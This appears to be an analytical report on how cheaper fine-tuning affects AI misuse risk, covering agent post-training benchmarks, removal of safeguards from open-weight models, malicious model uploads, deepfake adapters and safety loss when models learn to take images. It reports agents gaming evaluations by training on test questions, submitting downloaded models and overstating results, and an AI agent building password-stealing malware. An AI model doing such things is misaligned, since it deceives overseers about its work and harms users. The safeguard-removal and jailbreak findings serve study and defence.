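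Average results in March 2026 were more modest. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions. Part of the gain came from teaching the models to answer in the required format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1%.

Results also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Opus 4.6 raised the models' score from 1.5% to 75.9% on a test of calling software tools correctly, but only from 1.7% to 5.0% on competition mathematics. A different agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on the tool-calling test, where Google's own version scored 67%. Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had a single target, as most modifiers do. The tool-calling result may therefore be more useful to an evaluator than the average.

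Scores have risen since. Thinking Machines Lab reports that, on version 1.2 of the benchmark, the open-weight models GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.8%, 31.5% and 30.5% as the agent. Its own Inkling 2 Small scored 31.9%. Because the benchmark version changed, these scores are only roughly comparable with the March figures. They matter for threat models because a modifier can run an open-weight agent privately, where no provider can monitor the work or close the account.

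*TrainExplorer* (2026) tests agents on three small base models and compares the results with the developers' finished versions. The base version of one model, Qwen3-4B, scored 4.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that to 36.5%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. The agent's version beat the official one at tool calling, 93.5% to 84%, but scored far lower in creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%. Good prose is much harder to score automatically than a tool call, which a short program can check.

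Developers have also begun to use agents in this way. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly vague prompt. Inkling 2 Small was the agent in the $426 forecasting demonstration. According to 智东西, it detected that eight forecasts meant to vary at random had used the same random seed, and corrected this. It also abandoned reinforcement learning, which had made the forecasts overconfident.

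Thinking Machines also had Inkling fine-tune itself to answer without the letter "e". In about 27 minutes, the model wrote the fine-tuning job, ran it on Tinker and tested the result. This was an easy case because a one-line program can detect the letter.

PostTrainBench probably understates what agents can do for an ordinary modifier, who starts from a finished assistant and wants one change. But its tasks involve only text, and an agent that handles a text dataset well may still mishandle sampling rates or damaged recordings.

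Agents' results also vary widely from run to run. Opus 4.6's tool-calling average had a standard deviation of 17.8 points across three full runs. This is a problem for a company that needs one dependable result, but someone with time for five attempts can keep the best. They need a way to tell which attempt is best, though, and the agent's own report isn't enough. In Rank and colleagues' experiments, some agents trained on the test questions, and others submitted a finished model that they had downloaded. The museum could guard against this by testing the model on a few hundred recordings that the agent never sees.

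### Agents are much weaker at inventing methods

All of this work applies published methods. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a new one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to devise a better post-training technique without internet access. The benchmark was a human-designed method that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

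GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method also fell short of it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that none of its agents' research runs produced a fundamentally new method, although some models chose and carried out experiments much better than others.

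Current agents seem poor at coming up with new ideas. This weakness offers little protection against ordinary modifications, because the museum and the fraud ring can both use LoRA as published. It would matter more if a developer built a safeguard that withstood the known methods, because an attacker would then need a new idea.

### Data can cost more than everything else

The museum's 10,000 clips contain about 28 hours of speech. If someone has to transcribe them, and each hour of speech takes four hours to type (a common rule of thumb), the job takes about 111 hours. At $20 an hour, that costs roughly $2,200, or some 6,000 times the 36 cents for a single LoRA pass. An evaluator who counts only GPU time can therefore badly underestimate the cost of an honest project.

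How much data an adaptation needs depends mainly on what the model already knows, so the museum may not need all 10,000 clips. Adapting a text model took little data even in 2023, when Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples in *LIMA*. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Nearly all of the model's knowledge came from pretraining, and the examples taught it how to answer.

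Fine-tuning on images can take even fewer examples when the model is already familiar with the subject. Thinking Machines fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-VL model to classify pictures from four standard datasets and got reasonable accuracy with one labelled picture per category. When labels were scarce, Qwen3-VL also beat DINOv2, a smaller model trained only on images. Qwen3-VL could already recognise a golden retriever, so it only had to learn which label to use. More labels improved the results. A factory that wants to detect an unusual defect would likely need many more, because the model has probably never seen one.

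In the best-known work on small speech datasets, *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues pretrained a speech model on 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings and then fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. With a separate language model to help choose likely words, the speech model got 4.8% of words wrong on clear recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. Training on all 960 transcribed hours of the same collection lowered the best error rates to 1.8% and 3.3%.

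Those recordings were English audiobooks, and the model could only transcribe. Multimodal language models have also already been trained on large amounts of speech, so about an hour of recordings may be enough to adapt one to clear reading in a familiar language. Worn tapes of elderly speakers with strong accents would probably require more. The museum could find out how much by training on one hour, then on five, and stopping when more transcripts no longer reduced the errors on recordings it had kept out of training.

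Synthetic data lowers the cost of labels because another model can write the examples, and large developers use it too. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines used worked solutions from Kimi K3, filtered for correctness and good behaviour. In the exercise without the letter "e", Inkling wrote its own practice answers.

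Audio may gain the most from synthetic data, since a speech generator can read out any written dataset, as NVIDIA's did for part of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's training. Nobody has to record the speech, and the original text serves as a correct transcript. But generated voices tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones. If no generator can imitate the accents in the museum's archive, synthetic speech won't teach the model to recognise them.

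Synthetic examples also carry over the mistakes of the model that generated them, and they can't supply facts missing from that model. So they are most useful for changing a model's behavior or the form of its answers. A modifier who wants to add rare expertise still has to get it from documents or experts.

The table below compares what each part of a modification requires now with what it required in 2023. The evidence on skill is incomplete because the agent tests measured what agents do alone, not what a beginner achieves with an agent's help.

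| Requirement | Change since 2023 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | About a fifth cheaper for the same model, by one-year H100 rents up to April 2026; 3.4 times fewer operations where Inkling-Small can replace Inkling | Good for rents and operation counts; the developer's own tests for the models' similar performance |
| Time | No change in computing time for the same run on the same chip; human working time has probably fallen from days to hours | Weak: a few agent runs of 27 minutes to 9 hours 20 minutes, with no matching record from 2023 |
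| Skill | Much less for standard jobs, by an unknown amount; Claude agents rose from 9.9% on PostTrainBench with Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Good for agents on text tasks; little for images and audio |
| Text data | About 1,000 examples could already be enough in 2023; models can now write many of them | Good for the number of examples; no measurement of the saving |
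| Image data | One labelled picture per category can be enough for familiar subjects; size of any fall unknown | One company's demonstration |
| Audio data | No clear fall in the hours needed; synthetic speech makes some of those hours cheaper | Strong for transcribing clear English; indirect for multimodal language models |

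## Which threats change when modification gets cheaper

Cheaper fine-tuning matters only for people who couldn't afford it before. An evaluator therefore has to ask what was stopping each group that might modify a model, and whether that obstacle has shrunk.

Four cases cover most of the possible harm. A well-meaning user may weaken a model's safety by accident while modifying it. An attacker may remove the model's refusals or try to add a capability it lacks. Someone may also publish an altered model that other people trust.

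### What stands in the way in each case

As fine-tuning gets cheaper, more models could lose safeguards by accident. If cost is all that stops clinics from fine-tuning a model to summarise consultation notes, more of them will do it now that computing and skill are cheaper. They may not intend to change how the model answers a question about an overdose, but even harmless training data can weaken refusals, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). If one project in fifty produced a model that gives dangerous advice, a hundred projects a year would produce two such models and ten thousand would produce two hundred, even though the risk per project stayed the same.

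Noticing the damage from fine-tuning has probably not become easier as quickly as fine-tuning itself. An experienced engineer might run a safety test out of habit, but a coding agent told to improve the clinic's summaries may test only the summaries unless the clinic knows to ask for a safety test too.

Computing power was never much of an obstacle for a fraud ring that wanted a model to stop refusing requests, but lack of skill was. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes removing safeguards as work that used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open models they tested. The ring may not have to do this work itself, because altered copies of many models are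 free to download. It still has to run the model, which for the largest ones means renting a server.

Adding a missing capability depends mostly on data. If the ring wants a model to understand a dialect better, it can collect recordings and benefit from cheaper training. A group that wants help with a weapon has a harder problem, because synthetic examples can't supply knowledge that the available models lack. The group also needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Software can score some skills, but checking a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory. The cost of adding a capability has therefore probably fallen a good deal for skills that software can score, and much less for those that need physical testing.

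Better base models also leave fewer capabilities to add. Once an open model has the knowledge a group wants, the group only has to remove the refusals, which is far cheaper than adding the knowledge.

Someone who publishes an altered model for others to use has to win their trust, but may not need to fine-tune the model. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face in late November and finding five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the larger of the two campaigns, the attackers lured users with two models advertised as free of safeguards. The harmful code and instructions were outside the weights, so the attackers did not need to train anything. Such a scan would miss a model trained to misbehave.

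A fake model is also cheap to make. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a supposedly fine-tuned model, built by an AI agent, that instead of weights contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories the same day, and the security firm that discovered them saw no sign of a real victim.

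Cheaper fine-tuning helps a dishonest publisher in one way, by making it more affordable to attract users with a genuine improvement at some task. It also means honest mistakes can affect more people. If the clinic shares its summarising model, every clinic that downloads it also gets the weakened refusals.

### The objection that nothing has changed since 2023

Stanford HAI reports that in 2023 researchers found that a fine-tuning run costing well under a dollar could make two leading models answer most harmful requests. If removing refusals was already that cheap, further price drops can hardly have enabled anyone new to do it.

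The objection is right about computing costs. A hostile group that can spend a thousand dollars gains nothing when the price falls from one dollar to ten cents. But modifying a model also took work, and the number of altered models on Hugging Face suggests that this mattered. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, from January 2024 to early March 2026. For the first 22 months, people published about 89 new ones a month. Late in 2025 a free tool appeared that automated most of the work, and over the next four and a half months the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of people or groups publishing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

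GPU rental prices were rising during those months, so cheaper computing can't explain the increase. A lack of skill had evidently been holding people back. The tool produced a little over half of the new models. Roughly 155 a month were made in other or unknown ways, so the tool may not account for all the growth.

The models available for fine-tuning are also far more capable than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which the 2023 experiments used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and that its performance on cyber tasks was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

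A few dollars of fine-tuning now unlocks much more than it did in 2023. That is due to better models rather than cheaper modification, but it still matters for a threat model, which needs the price of a particular dangerous capability. Size still seems to limit which models people modify. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the altered models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop or a gaming card. But people can now modify the largest models too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 and other recent large models were on the site in November. In Anthropic's tests in September, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, without its safeguards, complied with every harmful request in a separate set.

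There is less evidence on new modalities, and as of March 2025 the misuse of altered multimodal language models was still mostly a prediction. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face up to that month, and it lists 99% of those with a stated task type as ordinary text generators. Still, a fraud ring would have obvious uses for a model that can listen and speak, and refusals learned from text may be weaker for speech.

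The objection also leaves out people who modify models for ordinary purposes, whose numbers have probably grown most. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put the number of models on Hugging Face at about 1.2 million, and Düzgün's scan covered 3.27 million. Many of these are copies or abandoned experiments, so the total is only a rough guide to the number of such people. Even so, 10a Labs found about 12,000 repositories connected with removing safeguards, well under 1% of the total. People who could weaken a model's refusals without noticing probably far outnumber those who remove them on purpose.

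So the objection applies to a skilled person who wants a particular text model to stop refusing, but not to people who lacked the skill or to accidents.

### One person pays and everyone downloads

For many hostile uses, the price of modification matters even less than the objection implies, because people share the results. If a thousand people want the same altered model, one of them can make it and share it with the other 999, who then don't pay for the modification whether it costs $1,000 or $10.

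| | Modification costs $1,000 | Modification costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person modifies their own copy | $1,000 each, $1 million in total | $10 each, $10,000 in total |
| One person modifies it and the others download it | $1,000 in total, or $1 per user | $10 in total, or 1 cent per user |

If people don't share fine-tuned models, the drop in cost saves each person $990, and anyone with $50 to spend can now fine-tune one. If 1,000 people share a model and split the bill, the drop saves each of them only 99 cents. Usually one person pays the whole bill, and the other 999 get the model free at either the old price or the new one.

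More generally, each user can make the modification or find a suitable shared copy, and will choose whichever is easier. Once a good copy is public, finding it takes almost no effort, so the cost of making the modification no longer affects anyone who downloads it. An estimate of that cost then shows how hard the modification was for the first person, which may have little to do with how many people end up with the model.

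A lower C still makes it more likely that there will be a first person to do it. Someone has to want the model enough to spend $1,000 on it, whereas a hobbyist may spend $10 out of curiosity, and may do so again for every new release. Cheaper modification should therefore lead to more altered models, covering more base models and appearing sooner after each release. Of the publishers 10a Labs found, 61% had published only one altered model, which suggests that many publish only occasionally.

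In the same data, the 3,471 original altered models had led to 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. 10a Labs also counted new applications built on such models, which rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, months before the jump in new altered models, and coincided with better tools for installing and running them. The developers had evidently been waiting for models that were easy to use, and cheaper modification would have helped them little.

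These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories, nobody checked its decisions against human judgements, and several repositories can hold the same weights.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model it identified. At that rate, a $1,000 modification costs about 6 cents per download, and a $10 one costs less than a tenth of a cent. A few very popular models raise the average, so a typical model has far fewer downloads. The number of people reached may be lower still, because one person may download the same model many times.

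Sharing also makes altered models hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 of the repackaged copies was gone from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies remained elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was a long way from offering such models to everyone without restriction. By that reasoning, a hosting site that refuses altered models could still hinder casual users, even if it did not affect capable groups.

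### When the cost of modification is irrelevant

Attackers don't need to fine-tune a model to remove its refusals if it already complies with harmful requests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or from carrying out offensive operations in a simulated network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Anyone with those aims would not have had to pay for this fine-tuning, whatever it cost.

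The danger then depends on how capable the model is, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. A full attack on the simulated company network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. In 41 separate tasks based on flaws in a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

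These results were preliminary and came from only a few tests. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten does not mean that the model could break into a well-run company. The testers also switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. An attacker would face those safeguards in the public versions but no effective ones in Kimi K3, so the practical difference between the closed models and Kimi K3 is smaller than the gap in scores.

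An evaluator first needs to establish whether the released model refuses at all, testing each kind of harm separately, because a model may decline questions about weapons but help with cyberattacks. An evaluator who looked only at the cost of removing Kimi K3's refusals would have missed the main finding.

Modification cost also stops mattering when the main obstacle is outside the model. Someone who wants to make a dangerous substance needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Without them, even a model that answers every question may not help much.

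### Does an unrestrained model add real harm?

The most direct evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent much of the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

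Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that could have been chance. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

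The trial suggests that lack of access to a permissive model was not the main obstacle for these novices. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. If that is right, removing refusals would have helped them only a little.

But the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and with so few successes the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were also novices, so the results don't show what a trained biologist could do with an unrestrained model. The organisers provided a working laboratory and the materials, and they separated the tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But the participants used models from mid-2025. GLM-5.2, which anyone can now download and modify, is about level overall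 with a closed model released several months after the trial ended, so it is probably stronger overall than the models the participants had.

The result also doesn't carry over to harms that take place entirely on a computer. A cyberattack requires no lab work, such as keeping cells alive, and in the Kimi K3 tests the model carried out the steps itself. The safety gap, which is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards, may matter much more for such harms.

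There is good evidence that people use unrestrained models, but much less evidence of how much harm results. Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers found hundreds of running open models with their guardrails removed. An AI classifier judged a quarter of the 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' data to be explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or hacking. The rest had potentially harmless functions, such as general chat and document processing. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". These figures don't include the number of victims or show what the same people would have done with an ordinary model and a search engine.

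### Harm already seen with shared image models

Sexual deepfakes provide clearer evidence. The models involved generate images, unlike language models that take images as input, but people adapt and share them in much the same way. On one sharing site, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted 34,439 models that users had labelled as depicting a celebrity. Four-fifths of these models were LoRA adapters, and people had downloaded the full set 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of about 2,000 deepfake models that the researchers examined more closely on two sites, 96% depicted women, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

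These figures fit the sharing argument well. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the models, so there were about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Nearly half of these users had shared a single model, and one had shared 975. People who downloaded an adapter did not pay to train it.

Cheaper training may not be the main reason for the growth. LoRA had existed since 2021, but uploads jumped in August 2024, when a more capable open image model came out. The better base model made the adapters more convincing and so more worth making.

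For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images with the models, so they could not establish how many produce sexual images. They also relied on users' labels and could see only public models. Download counts don't show how many images people made or how many people were harmed. Still, an adapter that imitates a real person without consent can do harm as soon as someone uses it, and using it requires no laboratory or further skill.

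*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from an anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026 and traced the adapted models that the forum's users shared. Nearly all the explicitly sexual models were available through a single archive. The site that first hosted them had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

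Private individuals were the targets in 55.8% of the deepfakes, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference arises because the earlier research included a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets. But Cui and colleagues also attribute the shift to newer tools that no longer need separate training for each person.

Private people had some protection because strangers have little reason to make and publish an adapter of someone's classmate or former partner. Anyone who wanted one had to pay the full cost of making it. A fall from $1,000 to $10 therefore makes a real difference, and a shared tool that works on anyone removes that cost.

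## What fine-tuning does to safety in models that take images

A clinic that wants a model to describe skin photographs can train a text model to accept images or fine-tune a model that already accepts them. Either approach can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training a text model to accept images can have this effect even before the clinic adds its own photographs.

### What a text model loses when it learns to see

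Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, tested whether harmful training data was to blame for the loss of safety. They started with Llama-2 Chat 7B, a text model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and added vision with a widely used public method. Before training, they discarded all data whose text or images were flagged as unsafe by classifiers. The first stage trained only the projector. The second trained the projector and the backbone together on conversations about images, while the vision encoder stayed frozen.

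The model became much less safe anyway. Its jailbreak success rate (JSR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on text-only tests. It was 96.2% on prompts with images. The original model couldn't take images, so only the text-only figures show how much safety was lost.

The model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after fine-tuning, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed any change. The model had also become less cautious in general. The original refused 68% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program, while the version with vision refused 19.6%.

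Lee and colleagues also tried freezing a group of layers that earlier research had linked to refusal. This lowered the text JSR from 58.6% to 41.3%, but the image JSR only from 97.3% to 91.5%. Freezing evidently preserved refusals mostly on text.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They gave three models 1,110 harmful written requests, each with a harmless picture that the model didn't need to answer it. One of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of the requests. The rate fell to 1.91% without the picture and to 5.52% when a written caption replaced it. With a blank image it was still 56.87%, so the content of the picture made little difference.

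The researchers then compared the model's internal vectors for the same requests with and without an image. The two kinds of input formed separate clusters, which supports the idea that an image can move a request out of the region where the backbone learned to refuse.

If so, moving the vector back should restore the refusal. The researchers took the vector for the request alone (h_t) and subtracted the vector for the request with a meaningless image (h_c). They added the difference to the vector for the request with its real image (h_o):

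h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and values around 1 worked best. The correction cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.53% to 3.15%. This is better evidence than the clusters because it shows that changing the vectors changes the behaviour. But the shift may not explain everything. On a second set of 330 prompts written to get around refusals, the same model gave unsafe answers to 21.52% with an image and 12.73% without one, a much smaller gap.

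*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an image to a request moves its vectors towards those of safe requests, so the model treats the request as less dangerous than it is. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) traces the gap between image and text vectors to pretraining and reports that it persists through fine-tuning. Models with a larger gap were more likely to answer harmful prompts. Fine-tuning such a model therefore probably leaves the weakness in place.

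### Newer models behave less predictably

Most of those experiments used models built on text models from 2023. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten later models, five of which refused more than 90% of harmful written requests whatever image came with the request. Gemma-4-31B refused 94.5% without an image and 98.2% with a blank one. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B still showed the earlier pattern, with its refusal rate falling from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one.

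The models refused less often when the harm was in the picture and the words were neutral. The researchers asked each model to list the steps of whatever activity an image showed. When the activity was harmful, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the image contained a written harmful request, they ranged from 61.7% to 100%. Current models seem better at refusing dangerous words inside a picture than at recognising a dangerous scene.

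Li and colleagues found a matching difference inside the models, where about five directions in the internal vectors captured safety for text but at least 50 were needed for images. This gives anyone modifying a model another reason to test images separately, since a repair that restores refusals in text may not affect every part of how the model represents harm in images.

Attaching a blank image to a request can make a model easier to jailbreak or more likely to refuse. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared otherwise identical requests with and without a blank image. The image raised the jailbreak success rate (JSR) of the open model Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%. It lowered the JSR of the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to zero, but also raised that model's refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects from 12% to 63%. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B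 refused about 30 percentage points more of these harmless questions when the image was attached, while three other open models showed no significant change.

Developers have probably trained some newer models to be so careful with images that including one makes a refusal more likely. Zhang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they could not confirm the cause. Their results show that an evaluator can't assume whether an image will make a model more or less likely to refuse. To measure what fine-tuning did, the evaluator needs scores with and without images for both the original and the modified model.

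### Gemma 3 after 1,500 harmful conversations

Fine-tuning a model that already takes images can also change how it answers questions unrelated to the training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) studied this in Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The researchers trained the model for one pass through 1,500 examples, each pairing a photograph of a face with a question that invited a racial stereotype and an answer that supplied one. They repeated the run with LoRA ranks from 8 to 256, so the largest adapter had 32 times as many trainable parameters as the smallest.

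The researchers then asked each version 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 in text alone, all ordinary and unrelated to the subject of the training. The study therefore measured whether the model volunteered harmful or prejudiced answers, not whether it refused harmful requests. When training on a narrow subject leads to harmful behavior on unrelated ones, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

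Another model scored each answer from 0 (no problem) to 100 (extremely harmful). Each version answered every question three times, and the table gives the averages of each version's highest score on each question.

| Version of Gemma3-4B | Questions with images | Questions in text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.37 | – |
| Fine-tuned, LoRA rank 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| Fine-tuned, LoRA rank 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |
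| Fine-tuned, LoRA rank 256 | 71.38 | – |

The damage grew with the rank but levelled off for image questions, where doubling the rank from 128 to 256 added less than a point.

The rank-8 model would have passed a text-only test, even though its answers about photographs averaged 39.12. Its text score was 1.19, at the bottom of a range that the judge was instructed to use only for odd wording with no bearing on safety.

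This is probably because every training example contained a photograph. The smallest adapter may have learned to answer badly only when an image was present, while larger ones learned to do so for text alone as well. Gulati and Raval suggest that the model uses both the image and the words to produce these answers. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### How much weight the scores can bear

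The study covers one model with 4 billion parameters and lists this as a limitation. Fine-tuning might weaken safety either more or less in a larger model, or in one with more safety training on images.

The scoring also makes the damage look large because it keeps the worst of three answers. If 30% of a model's answers to a question are bad, the chance that at least one of three is bad is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. When Gulati and Raval averaged all three answers instead, the rank-128 score on image questions fell from 70.71 to 55.23. The damage still increased with rank and was greater with images, so keeping the worst answer did not create the pattern. The average is a better guide to a typical answer, but the worst of three is closer to what a clinic should worry about if it will use the model thousands of times.

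The judge's instruction to choose the higher score when unsure also pushes scores upward. The original model was judged under the same instruction and still scored only 1.37.

A more serious problem is that the judge counts misdescribing a picture as misalignment. In one example, the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the judge scored the answer 95. Some of the image score may therefore reflect a model that has become worse at recognizing what is in images. The text and image tests also used different questions, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to the picture alone. Asking the same questions with a photograph and with a written description of it would have been a cleaner comparison.

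The paper gives the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful examples and for a model, apparently rank 128, whose training data was only 10% harmful. Two different runs could match to the second decimal in both the score and the margin of error, but a copying mistake is much more likely. The paper has no table of results that would settle which figure is right, so the two should count as one result. The possible error affects the claim that 10% harmful data is enough to cause severe damage and the exact size of the rank-8 image score, but not the contrast at rank 128 (70.71 against 41.19).

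In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in text models but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. If the same holds for models that take images, another set of equally harmful conversations could produce a much higher or lower score than the set about faces.

The clinic's training data would normally contain nothing like those conversations, and there is less evidence about the effect of ordinary image data. When Lee and colleagues trained one vision model further on harmless conversations about images, its JSR fell only slightly, from 58.7% to 57.6% on text and from 97.3% to 93.1% on images. But that model already had little safety to lose. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless recordings alone can seriously damage safety in models that take audio, so the clinic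 should not assume that harmless photographs are safe to train on.

### Repairing a model after honest fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tuned a model with LoRA and kept the adapter as a separate file can discard the adapter and go back to the original model. This restores whatever safety the developer built in, and only the fine-tuning is lost. The other repairs are for people who want to keep what the model learned from fine-tuning.

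The most common remedy is to train on safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and usually include some harmless requests with normal answers. Lee and colleagues tried this on their version of Llama-2 with vision, both by mixing the safety examples into the vision training and by training on them afterwards. They also merged two finished models, a method explained below the table.

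| Version of Llama-2 Chat 7B | JSR, text | JSR, images | Harmless questions refused | Accuracy on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vision training | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| After vision training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Safety examples added afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Merged model | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6% |

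Mixing the examples into the fine-tuning data protected the model well on image inputs but hardly at all on text. Adding them after fine-tuning protected it on both, but it then refused nearly three-quarters of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

The fall in accuracy to 42.3% is less alarming than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one of the three tests, where each question has two possible answers. The model scored 2% on that test, while guessing would have scored about 50%. It had probably stopped answering in the expected format, since its scores on the other two tests fell by only about three and five percentage points. A clinic could find the same fault in its own model by reading a few dozen answers.

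Safety data needs to include images. Lee and colleagues trained another vision model on pairs of better and worse answers. With text-only pairs, the image JSR fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Pairs with images cut it to 14.0% and also cut the text JSR from 64.7% to 19.5%. However, refusals of harmless questions again rose, from 14.4% to 42.0%.

The computing is cheap. Training on safety examples took about an hour on four H100s, which would cost about $16 at Sarı's on-demand price. Training on pairs of answers took about 18 hours, or about $280. The clinic is more likely to have trouble obtaining suitable examples and checking the result.

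Merging combines the weights of two models that share the same structure. Lee and colleagues used the model that had received safety examples afterwards and another that they had trained further on image conversations:

merged weights = 0.4 × safe model + 0.6 × conversational model

Each weight in the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two original models, so merging needs no training once both exist. The merged model was about as safe as the safe model and kept most of the other model's accuracy. The clinic could merge its skin-photograph model with a safety-trained version of the same base model and try several proportions of the two.

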